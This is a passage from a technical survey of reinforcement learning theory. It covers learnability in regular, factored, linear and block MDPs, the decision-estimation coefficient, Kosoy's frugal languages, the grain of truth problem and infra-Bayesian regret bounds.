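The switch with the unreliable lamp is not a regular decision process, because the agent's belief about it can take infinitely many values, each giving a different probability for the next reading, and no finite automaton can keep track of them all. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) give an example of a regular decision process in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*. An agent crosses a grid with two rows and m columns. In each column an enemy stands in one of the two cells, with a fixed probability for each cell, and these probabilities swap throughout the grid whenever the agent runs into an enemy. The automaton needs only 2m states, because it records just the column and whether the probabilities are swapped.

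Ronca and De Giacomo's algorithm acts at random, restarts from time to time, and groups histories that seem to give the same probabilities for what happens next. A long history may never occur twice, so the algorithm pools evidence from the many histories in each group. The groups become the states of an ordinary MDP, which the algorithm solves by value iteration. With high probability it finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of actions and computing steps it takes is polynomial in the accuracy, the confidence and seven properties of the world.

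Four of these properties are the number of actions, the effective horizon, the largest reward and the number of automaton states. The other three describe how much the agent can learn by acting at random. Every automaton state must be reasonably likely to occur under random actions, any two states must differ noticeably in the probability of some later sequence, and no possible observation may be too rare. Ronca and De Giacomo show that a polynomial guarantee must depend on all seven, assuming that noisy parity functions are hard to learn. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in some unknown selection of bits is odd, and "noisy" means that some of the outputs are wrong.

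Kosoy considers the requirement that random actions reach every state an interesting starting point, but clearly not general enough. Random actions reach every state easily in the grid. But suppose a visible staircase has 40 steps, "up" climbs one step, and "down" returns the agent to the bottom. An agent acting randomly from the bottom has about a 1 in a trillion chance of reaching the top without falling back, so the guarantee is nearly useless. UCRL2, which observes the state and explores optimistically, would learn the staircase in polynomial time.

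The requirement can't simply be dropped. An automaton with 42 states can follow the password game with 21 digits, because it has to record only how many digits the agent has typed, whether they are all correct so far, and whether the terminal is unlocked. Kosoy originally asked for a regret bound based on the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter, but the password game rules out a polynomial bound of this kind, as it ruled out the one based on description length. The theory still lacks a condition that excludes hidden passwords but admits the staircase.

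### Finding states in the history

One can also start from completely general environments and look for a useful state. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Hutter proposes that the agent search for a map Φ from histories to states such that the next state and reward depend, at least approximately, only on the current state and action. The agent can then use methods for finite MDPs without knowing the states in advance. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) mentions that a standard alternative to grouping histories in this way is to measure their similarity.

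Choosing Φ involves a trade-off. If Φ maps every history to the same state, the states are perfectly predictable but carry no information about the rewards. If Φ gives each history its own state, no information is lost, but the agent never sees a state twice. Hutter prefers the map that allows the shortest encoding of the states and rewards together, given the actions. If the agent sees three switches through a camera with 1,000 pixels, a good map reduces each image to one of eight settings.

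*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) points out that the belief in a POMDP is a function of the history, so it is one possible map Φ, though it has infinitely many values. An implementation described in *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) searches for a good finite map, runs Q-learning on the resulting states, and refines the map as the history grows. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved that the approach is consistent in the limit of long histories. A guarantee for finite histories would also have to account for the search, because the number of possible maps is enormous.

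In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) keep AIXI's mixture of environments but make the class small enough to compute with. They write the history in bits and consider only environments in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. A prediction suffix tree represents each environment. The tree branches on the most recent bit, then on the one before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit.

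The prior of a tree is 2 to the power of minus its size, where the size is the number of nodes without the leaves at the maximum depth. With D = 10, the tree that ignores the history has weight 1/2, while the full tree has weight 2⁻¹⁰²³. There are about 10¹⁸¹ trees of depth up to 10, but the agent doesn't have to examine them separately. At each node above the maximum depth, it averages two probabilities for the data seen there:

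P(node) = ½ · P(if the tree stops here) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch)

The result at the root is exactly the weighted average over all the trees. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so the agent updates 11 nodes. It plans by sampling possible futures from the mixture, which is the "Monte Carlo" in the title of the longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009).

This class is much smaller than AIXI's, but it includes the alternating world where the repeat-or-switch rule failed. In that world, the last action, its reward and the current action determine the next reward, so three bits of context are enough.

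Suffix trees have more trouble with worlds that require a long memory. Suppose a switch has a lamp that reliably shows its position, but only on every twentieth step. The next reading depends on the last one and on whether the agent has flipped the switch an even or odd number of times since then. An automaton can track this world with 40 states, while a suffix tree needs more than a million leaves, one for each sequence of 20 flips and waits. But the shorter description doesn't make the world much easier for Ronca and De Giacomo's algorithm, because just after a reading, the two positions of the switch differ only in what the lamp will show 20 steps later, and any particular sequence of 20 random actions has a probability of about one in a million.

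## What structure makes very large worlds learnable?

The guarantees for finite worlds weaken as the number of states grows, whether or not the agent sees the state, and realistic worlds have too many states for these guarantees to be useful. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a world of n objects, each in one of m conditions, which has mⁿ states. With twenty objects and ten conditions, there are 10²⁰ states, and an agent that visited a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to see them all. A useful guarantee must therefore depend on some smaller number, which is possible only if the world has a structure that lets the agent apply what it learns in one state to many others.

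### Many small tables

In a factored MDP, the state is a list of variables, and the next value of each variable depends only on the action and on a few of the current values. Write cᵢ for the current values that matter to variable i. The transition probabilities are then a product:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | c₁, a) · P₂(s₂′ | c₂, a) · … · Pₙ(sₙ′ | cₙ, a)

On the panel with 30 switches, the next position of a switch depends only on its current position and the action. Each switch's table has 2 × 31 = 62 rows, so the whole panel needs 1,860 rows instead of 33 billion. In general, if each of n variables has m possible values and depends on k variables, the n tables have n · mᵏ · A rows in total, where A is the number of actions. The number of rows grows exponentially with k, but k can stay small in a very large world.

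An agent that knows which variables influence which can combine its evidence about a switch from all the settings of the panel, which UCRL2 cannot do. Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 2014 that, for such an agent, versions of optimism and posterior sampling have regret of order √T, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the small tables. They assumed that the world restarts at regular intervals and that the agent already has a method for planning.

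The reward also has to break into small parts, and in the switch world it doesn't. The agent is rewarded only when all 30 switches are right, so if the goal is hidden, it still has to try the panel's settings one by one. If each correct switch instead added 1/30 to the reward, the agent could flip each switch once, undo any flip that lowered the reward, and find the goal in at most 60 steps.

The password game shows why small tables help. Whether the terminal unlocks depends on all 21 digits, so that variable alone needs a table with more than two million rows. A designer could replace this table with a chain of 21 checks, each depending on one digit and the previous check. In a factored MDP the agent sees every variable, so it would see which check failed first and could correct that digit on the next attempt. It would fail at most 21 times instead of about a million. The agent would lose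 this advantage if the checks were hidden from it.

Planning in factored worlds is still PSPACE-hard in general, because the game in which an agent and a coin take turns setting the variables of a formula fits into small tables, with one variable for each clause and a few more to combine the clauses. The diameter can also be misleadingly large. If 30 switches each jump to a random position at every step, a particular setting takes about a billion steps to appear, even though the agent controls nothing and so can't lose anything by acting badly. Ziping Xu and Ambuj Tewari proposed the factored span in 2020 to replace the diameter in such cases.

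### A few numbers for each step

In a linear MDP, a short list of d known numbers describes each combination of state and action, and the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in those numbers. Imagine a game with a billion positions and three urns. Each urn contains slips that name positions and has a fixed average reward. In each position, every action has its own probabilities of drawing from urn 1, 2 or 3, and the slip drawn determines the next position. The agent knows these three probabilities for every action, so d is 3, but it doesn't know the rewards or what is in the urns.

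Let wᵢ be the reward from urn i plus the average value of the positions on its slips. If φᵢ(s, a) is the probability that action a in position s draws from urn i, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)w₁ + φ₂(s, a)w₂ + φ₃(s, a)w₃

If the three urns are worth 10, 4 and 0, an action with odds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 is worth 4. The agent needs only three numbers for each remaining step, even though the game has a billion positions. It can estimate them by working backwards from the last step and averaging over the slips it has seen. This makes both planning and learning efficient. In 2019 Chi Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret after T steps is of order √(d³H³T), where H is the number of steps before the world restarts. Its computing time is polynomial and doesn't depend on the number of states. With d = 3 and H = 10, the bound falls below T after about 27,000 steps, ignoring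 constants and logarithms.

This efficiency requires a very restrictive assumption. Waiting on the 30-switch panel leaves each of the 2³⁰ settings unchanged, so a linear model of the panel needs at least 2³⁰ urns, one for each setting. A world that is simple to describe part by part can therefore have no short linear description. The agent must also know the numbers φ in advance. If it doesn't, the problem becomes learning a low-rank MDP, which is much harder.

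### Many images of few states

Block MDPs are large because the agent receives rich observations, such as images. They have few states, and each observation can come from only one of them. The panel of three switches seen through a 1,000-pixel camera is a block MDP if every image that can occur determines the setting. An agent that knew the decoder, the function from images to settings, could plan with a table of 32 rows.

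The agent does not know the decoder, but it has a set Φ of candidates that includes the right one. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) explains that the number of episodes the agent needs is polynomial in the size of the small hidden MDP and in log |Φ|, and doesn't depend on the number of possible images. If each candidate is a program of 10,000 bits, Φ has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, but the logarithm to base 2 is only 10,000. Computing time is the problem, because without further assumptions on Φ, the known algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ| itself. Block structure also doesn't help when the number of hidden states is large, as it is for a camera pointed at 30 switches, which have about a billion possible settings.

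### Exploring can be harder than predicting

Learning a decoder looks like a task for ordinary supervised learning. In the regression problem for block MDPs, the learner receives images labelled 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 depends only on the hidden state, and must predict that probability for new images. Deep networks often do this well, although theorists can't fully explain why. Theorists therefore often assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves some prediction problem, and ask whether the agent can do the rest of its work efficiently.

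Reinforcement learning in block MDPs is at least as hard as regression, and Golowich and colleagues give evidence that it is strictly harder. Their first result concerns exploration without rewards, in which the agent has to find a small set of policies that between them reach every hidden state about as often as possible. It assumes that learning parity functions from noisy labels, each correct with probability 1/2 + δ, takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. Under this assumption, for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which this exploration takes at least (HAS log |Φ|)^C times as long as accurate regression, where S is the number of hidden states.

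The proof relates both problems to learning parities from noisy examples. Regression in this family is no harder than learning a parity with relatively little noise, while an agent that could explore efficiently could learn a parity with much more noise. The images an agent sees in sequence are related, so the proof also has to show that noisy parities remain hard to learn when the errors in small batches of examples depend weakly on each other.

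The family leaves out some block MDPs with decoders in Φ, and regression is easy only for images that an agent could encounter in one of the family's worlds. This restriction seems fair, since an agent would have no other data. Golowich and colleagues left open whether one can prove the separation without it.

Their second result concerns agents that do receive rewards. It assumes that pseudorandom permutations exist, which are efficient ways of scrambling data that nobody without the key can distinguish from a random rearrangement. Under this assumption, there is a set of decoders for which no efficient algorithm can learn to maximise reward, even with a regression oracle. This rules out building an agent from regression alone, whereas the first result compares the time that the two problems actually take. Regression is enough in some special cases, such as worlds with a single step or deterministic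 transitions.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild condition on Φ, an oracle for two-context regression is both necessary and sufficient for exploring block MDPs efficiently. In two-context regression, each example contains two images, and the probability of the label depends on both hidden states. For instance, the agent can collect pairs of images taken before and after flipping switch 2, shuffle the images among half of the pairs, and learn to distinguish genuine pairs from shuffled ones. To do this well, it has to extract information about the panel from each image, even though nobody has labelled the panel's settings.

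If the agent can return to any image it has already seen and try again, as in a computer game with saved positions, ordinary regression becomes sufficient for learning block MDPs efficiently. But Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression oracle is not sufficient for low-rank MDPs, even with such resets. Block MDPs are a special case of low-rank MDPs, so an efficient method for block MDPs may not extend to all low-rank MDPs.

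### A score for any class

Each of the three structures has its own proof of learnability. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced in 2021, measures how hard any class of worlds is to learn. It applies to learning in rounds. In each round, the agent picks a policy π, follows it for one episode, and sees the observations and rewards. The true world M stays the same across rounds.

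Suppose the agent's current estimate of the world is M̄, which may be a mixture of several members of the class. The agent chooses probabilities p for its next policy, and an adversary then chooses the true world M to maximise

expected loss of π in M − γ × expected evidence against M̄

The loss is the value of the best policy for M minus the value of π. The evidence is the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q, the distributions that M and M̄ give for what the agent will see. This distance is Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for incompatible ones. The number γ is the amount of loss that one unit of evidence offsets. DEC(γ) is the adversary's result when the agent makes the best choice of p against the worst estimate M̄. It is high if the agent could lose a lot of reward in some world without getting much evidence that its estimate is wrong.

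The combination lock has a high coefficient. Let M̄ be an even mixture of all N possible locks, so that every combination has a 1 in N chance of working. However the agent spreads its attempts, it tries some combination with probability at most 1/N. If that combination is the right one, the agent loses nearly 1 on average and gains only about 3/N of evidence in expectation. For a lock with 30 binary choices, the coefficient stays above 1/2 until γ reaches about 180 million. If a display reveals the right combination at the end of each round, every attempt gives the same information, and the coefficient falls to 0 at γ = 1.

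The coefficient leads directly to an upper bound on regret. By definition, the agent can keep its expected loss in each round to at most DEC(γ) plus γ times the expected evidence in that round. A good method of updating the estimate keeps the total evidence over all rounds to about log |M|, where |M| is the number of worlds in the class. After T rounds, the regret is therefore at most about

T · DEC(γ) + γ · log |M|

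For A levers that each pay with their own unknown probability, DEC(γ) is on the order of A/γ. With 10 levers, 10,000 rounds and log |M| = 10, the best choice is γ = 100, which makes each term 1,000 and the regret about 2,000, ignoring constants. In linear and block MDPs, the coefficient is also at most a polynomial in the relevant small numbers, divided by γ, so regret grows on the order of √T.

The coefficient also gives lower bounds, but those in the original paper didn't quite match the upper bounds, so Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han proposed a different version in 2023. In this version, the adversary may choose only worlds that give the agent at most a set allowance of expected evidence against M̄. Under mild conditions, the best possible regret is at least about T times the coefficient with an allowance of 1/T, and at most about T times the coefficient with an allowance of log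 |M| / T. The two bounds therefore differ mainly by the factor log |M| in the allowance. In 2024, Fan Chen and colleagues closed this gap up to polynomial factors for convex classes, which contain all mixtures of their members.

The coefficient does not account for computation time. Suppose each round of the cipher world shows a random number instead of the next one in order. The coefficient is then low enough to guarantee a regret of about the length of the key, but under the cryptographic assumption no polynomial-time agent can do noticeably better than guessing. The general algorithm also requires finding the best p against every world in the class, which is feasible only in special cases. Restarting the world after every episode also rules out permanent traps. The standard bounds assume the true world is in the class, although researchers have extended the coefficient to imprecise models.

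### What the agent has to be given

The decision-estimation coefficient is best suited to agents that start with a class of possible worlds. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* points out that an agent may instead have only a class of value functions or a class of policies. Either gives the agent less information than a class of worlds, because a world determines the values and the values determine a policy. Wen Sun and colleagues proved in 2019 that in some factored MDPs, an algorithm that models the world needs polynomially many episodes, while any algorithm that can access states only through a class of value functions needs exponentially many.

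For these agents, theorists often use a condition called coverability. It holds with a small constant C if, at each step, some fixed distribution over states gives every state at least 1/C times the highest probability that any policy in the class can give it. In the urn game, an even mixture of the three urns satisfies this with C = 3 after the first move. In a block MDP, C is at most the number of hidden states. But if an agent can reach every setting of the 30-switch panel, C is 2³⁰, so coverability fails for one of the simplest factored worlds.

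Even with coverability, existing algorithms that learn values usually require Bellman completeness, which means that applying one round of value iteration to any value function in the class must give a function that is also in the class. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this a strange assumption because adding a single function to the class can make it false, whereas engineers usually expect a larger network to be at least as good as a smaller one. The paper leaves open whether coverability is enough if we assume only that the class contains the correct value function. It is enough when the agent can return to states it has already visited.

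### Languages that keep planning cheap

Linear MDPs allow efficient planning but exclude the switch panel, while factored MDPs include the panel but allow worlds in which planning is intractable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also objects that the classes with feasible learning algorithms usually lack a bias toward simple hypotheses and are too limited to model the real world. Kosoy instead proposes languages she calls frugal, in which worlds with short descriptions require little computation to plan in. Such a language should also be rich enough to describe sophisticated worlds and, if traps are excluded, allow an efficient learning algorithm with a good regret bound.

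One candidate is compositional polytope MDPs, a language that combines small finite MDPs by two operations. The first puts independent processes side by side. Suppose the 30 switches form ten panels of three, each with its own goal and reward. Only one panel is active at a time, and the world switches between them often enough that none is neglected. The 30 switches have over a billion settings, but the agent can plan for each panel separately, using ten tables of 32 rows.

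The second operation combines a slow process with faster ones. Suppose a robot moves between rooms, each with a panel of three switches. At most steps only the panel changes, but occasionally the robot moves to another room. The fraction of its time in a room that the robot keeps the left switch on affects where it goes next. In the slow process of moving between rooms, this fraction is the action. Keeping the switch on may have no value in itself, but it is valuable as a way to reach a better room. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that the operation could formalise this kind of instrumental value.

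Planning is efficient because of the geometry of what the agent can achieve. In a small MDP, linear equations and inequalities determine which long-run shares of time are achievable, since the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These shares form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and a computer can find its best point in polynomial time. For independent processes, the planner solves each problem separately. For a slow process, it first works out which shares each room allows and how much reward they bring, then plans the route between rooms, treating those shares as actions. Definitions can reuse earlier ones, so a short list of definitions can describe a world with exponentially many states and still allow planning in time polynomial in the length of the list.

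The planning claim applies when the faster processes run for many steps between the slow ones and when rewards satisfy certain conditions. The total reward of independent parts must be a weighted sum of their rewards, which excludes the original panel, where all 30 switches must be right at once. Parts that sit side by side also cannot affect one another, which rules out colliding objects. The language may therefore be frugal without being rich enough, and it may need more operations. Kosoy lists the regret bounds as an open problem, first for agents with unlimited computation and then for efficient ones.

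String machines, the second candidate, build large automata from small ones. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats every 30 symbols must remember 30 symbols, so it needs more than a billion states. We can instead connect 30 small automata, one for each position in the cycle. Each remembers one symbol and needs fewer than 100 states. String machines can also build and run other machines. Without restrictions on this, they can express any computation, and the earlier difficulties return.

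In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) restrict string machines by assigning a size to the objects a machine builds and limiting how much each piece of input can add to that size. They prove that, under certain conditions, machines with such limits run in polynomial time. The results cover only deterministic machines, and they bound the time needed to run a machine, not the time needed to plan or learn in the world it describes.

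Çataltepe and Kosoy also give a reason to expect that some compact language exists. Machine learning systems cope with environments that would need exponentially many states if described as automata. The systems have too little memory to store those states, so they must be exploiting some structure. Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning already uses something like the prior she is looking for. If so, understanding why deep learning works could reveal the language, but this is a conjecture.

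In a later comment on her 2023 article, Kosoy described the search for a frugal language as "still very much open". The clearest progress since then is in prediction. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives predictors that use little time and memory and make few mistakes on sequences with short descriptions of certain kinds. One kind is a straight-line program, a list of definitions in which each new string joins two earlier ones. If the first string is 01 and each later one is two copies of the one before, 30 definitions produce a sequence of about a billion symbols. Another kind is a small automaton that reads a position written in a fixed base and outputs the symbol there.

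These measures of simplicity avoid the problem the speed priors have with ciphers. A cipher's output must count as complex by Kosoy's measures, because otherwise her predictors would break the cipher. Two sequels consider other measures. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers automata that read the digits of a position starting from the last, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a trade-off between how much a description language can express and how efficiently a predictor can learn it. All three papers are about sequences the learner can't influence, so the results don't yet extend to exploration or planning.

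## What can be proved when the real world is outside the class?

Almost every guarantee described so far assumes that the true environment belongs to the class. But a class small enough for efficient learning rarely contains the real world, and a learner whose hypotheses are all false can remain confident in a false one forever. Theorists have responded in four ways. They enlarge the class to include environments that contain the agents learning over it, add a penalty to the guarantee for the distance between the class and the true environment, allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, or compare the learner with rivals instead of with the best policy for the true environment.

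### Why the truth is usually missing

An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so none of them can exactly describe a world that contains the agent's own hardware. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity. It also affects an agent that plans to modify itself, because such an agent needs a model of itself. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy compared the difficulty to a paradox in which someone tells you a prediction of what you will do, and you can then do the opposite.

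A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that learning a hypothesis doesn't always require simulating it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of nodes and links and returns either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number in general. But if the learner asks about a network of n nodes that are all linked, the first function gives n and the second gives 1, so one question is enough to tell which function it is. Someone replied in the same discussion that this was true but that such cases were contrived. To help in practice, a class would have to contain an exact description of the universe, be feasible to learn, and be one that people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe.

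Other agents cause the same problem even in a small world. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies repeatedly, and each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability. To do well against every such opponent, Alice has to count Bob's past choices and respond to them. But then her choices depend on the history, so she is not an opponent Bob considers possible. If both players add counting strategies to their classes, a strategy that does well against the larger class may again lie outside it. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment positive weight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the grain of truth problem as finding a general and natural class that contains a learner for the class itself.

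### A learner that becomes more certain and stays wrong

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the harm with a Bayesian learner who watches a sequence of coin tosses. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After n tosses with k heads, it gives the next head a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin has a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it. If heads and tails simply alternate, the estimate converges to 1/2, the best hypothesis in the class.

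Now suppose the sequence consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 1,023 tosses, the learner has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, and is about 95% sure that the probability of heads is within 0.03 of 1/3. The next 1,024 tosses are all heads. After them, the learner is about 95% sure that the probability is within 0.02 of 2/3. The next 2,048 tosses are all tails. The learner keeps growing more confident, but at the end of each run it favours the outcome that will not appear in the next run.

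If the learner has to guess each toss, it gets the first third of every run wrong, including 341 tosses in the run of 1,024 heads. A rule that repeats the last outcome makes only about ten mistakes in all 2,047 tosses. The learner can't reach this rule by Bayesian updating, because the rule is not in its class.

### Classes that contain their own agents

One response is to find a class large enough to include the agents that learn it. Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein did this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. Given a program and a number p, a reflective oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

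Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be false too. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. For the same reason, two players of matching pennies who use the oracle to predict each other can settle on showing heads half the time.

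As with AIQI, the class consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Such a program can also compute the Bayes-optimal agents for this class, so a world that contains one of these agents belongs to the class.

Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may settle for a poor policy, as AIXI does. But if all the players use Thompson sampling, then for any ε > 0 they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Leike notes that this doesn't imply cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated game, so two Thompson samplers may end up doing that.

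*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends these results. For any computable game, it gives a class of strategies that has a grain of truth and whose members are all limit computable, like near-optimal versions of AIXI. Some of these strategies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know the game. The paper claims to solve the grain of truth problem, but Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open.

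The disagreement is partly about what counts as natural. Kosoy objected on AXRP that the agents must agree in advance on an oracle and on the type of prior. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road without rules, and each asks a reflective oracle which side the other will choose and then picks the same side. One oracle can consistently answer "left" for both, and another can answer "right". If the drivers consult different oracles, both predictions are false and they crash. The theory doesn't explain how agents that have never met would share an oracle. This objection seems strong for agents with different designers but weaker for copies of a single system.

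*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the separation between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. A central case is an agent that interacts with copies of itself. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, its own choice is evidence about the copy's choice. It therefore predicts a reward of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does.

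If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The paper obtains the grain of truth from a reflective oracle, so no ordinary computer can run the paper's universal version.

### Paying for the distance to the class

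A second response keeps the class small and accepts a loss that depends on how far the truth is from it. The guarantee has the form

regret up to time T ≤ B(T) + c · T · d(μ, M)

where d(μ, M) is the distance from the true environment μ to the nearest member of the class M, B(T) grows more slowly than T, and c is a constant that depends on the class. If μ belongs to M, the distance is zero and the usual guarantee remains. Otherwise the agent may lose up to c · d(μ, M) at every step, however long it runs.

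Suppose the class contains only switch panels that always work, but on the real panel one flip in a hundred fails. For each flip, the nearest model's transition probabilities are off by a total of 0.02. With three switches the diameter is about 3, so by the calculation behind UCRL2's bound, an agent that plans with this model misjudges the value of the next state by at most about 0.03. A loss of that order may be acceptable, but the first failed flip rules out every hypothesis of a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only reliable panels, so the algorithm has to tolerate model errors to achieve such a guarantee.

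Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out two limitations of results of this kind: most concern agents that learn values without modelling the world, and they typically require a good approximation in every state. Realistic models usually work in some regions and fail in others. A model that is exact in seven of the panel's eight settings and completely wrong in the eighth has the largest possible distance from the truth, even if the agent hardly ever visits the eighth.

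Agnostic learning avoids measuring this distance by comparing policies directly. The agent has a set Π of policies and must find one whose value is within ε of the best in Π, whatever the true MDP is. If Π contains the best policy for each member of M, and the true MDP is close to M, then some policy in Π is nearly optimal, which recovers the formula above.

In ordinary supervised learning, theorists know exactly when agnostic learning is possible. The condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Reinforcement learning is much harder. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a known lower bound for worlds that restart every H steps. For some sets Π, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

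min(A^H, |Π|, S·A) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, S is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies. With 2 actions and 30 steps, A^H is about a billion. If Π and the state space are at least as large, the agent can do little better than try the possible sequences of actions one by one, as with the combination lock.

Jia and colleagues therefore look for sets Π that avoid this problem. They define the spanning capacity of Π as the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at a single step in any deterministic MDP. Suppose each policy in Π always takes action 0, except in one state where it takes action 1. There can be any number of such policies, but each run contains at most one action 1, so the spanning capacity for H = 30 is 31 instead of a billion. The agent can collect useful data by picking one of the 30 steps at random, taking action 1 there,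 and taking action 0 at all other steps.

If the agent has a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, a small spanning capacity is both necessary and sufficient for learning from a reasonable number of samples, up to a factor of log |Π| and a polynomial in H. Without a simulator, it is still necessary but not sufficient. Jia and colleagues construct a set with bounded spanning capacity for which the agent needs more than polynomially many episodes. If the set also satisfies a condition called the sunflower property, their algorithm POPLER learns efficiently from episodes alone.

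These results don't require the agent to have a correct model of the world, but they do require a fixed MDP that restarts. If an opponent can change the world's behaviour between episodes, useful guarantees relative to the best choice in hindsight can become impossible. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of worlds in which regret relative to that choice must be exponential in the horizon.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

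Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis leave some probabilities unspecified, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every observation. For example, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may state only that every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0. It then consists of all probability distributions that satisfy this statement. In general, such a set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and theorists call it a credal set. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across them.

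On AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis they can run takes little computation. If the odd bits are uncomputable, no such hypothesis is true, but it is still true that the even bits are 0. Some Bayesian methods can learn this: Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor learns that the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits are. But that predictor is uncomputable, and a feasible Bayesian learner has no such general guarantee.

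*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the decision rule with a betting game. A predictor called Omega has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is yes with probability 1/2. Omega can predict the true answers and the agent's answers, and chooses which question to ask. The agent may bet yes, bet no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

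A Bayesian agent who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether the bet will be right expects to gain 5 cents per round. But the agent is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that the agent will get wrong. The true average is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

so the agent loses about 47 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves Omega's choice open. The worst case for any way of betting is then a loss, while refusing is worth exactly 0, so the agent refuses. It doesn't need a model of how Omega makes its predictions.

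Learning requires a class of such hypotheses. Let Q be one of them, and let Q(a) be the set of distributions it allows after action a. The value that Q guarantees is

V(Q) = max over a of min over P in Q(a) of the expected reward under P

Appel and Kosoy define the regret of a policy π with respect to Q as

max over environments μ consistent with Q of [T · V(Q) − expected total reward of π in μ]

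An environment is consistent with Q if it always picks its distribution from the allowed set. It may change its choices over time and react to the agent's past actions. If this regret is sublinear for every Q in the class, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to V(Q) or exceeds it whenever Q is true. If several hypotheses are true, the guarantee holds for the one with the highest value. An "action" can be a policy for a whole episode, so the framework covers reinforcement learning in worlds that restart.

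Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient to these hypotheses. For worlds with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where an adversary picks each transition from an unknown set, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) after T episodes, ignoring logarithms. The previous bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with T but more slowly with S. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the new bound is smaller only after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can also achieve regret of order √T.

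Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem called linear robust bandits. The agent repeatedly chooses a point x and sees an outcome y, and the reward is a linear function of both. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating x to the average outcome, and an adversary may choose any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. The agent must learn the equations from noisy outcomes.

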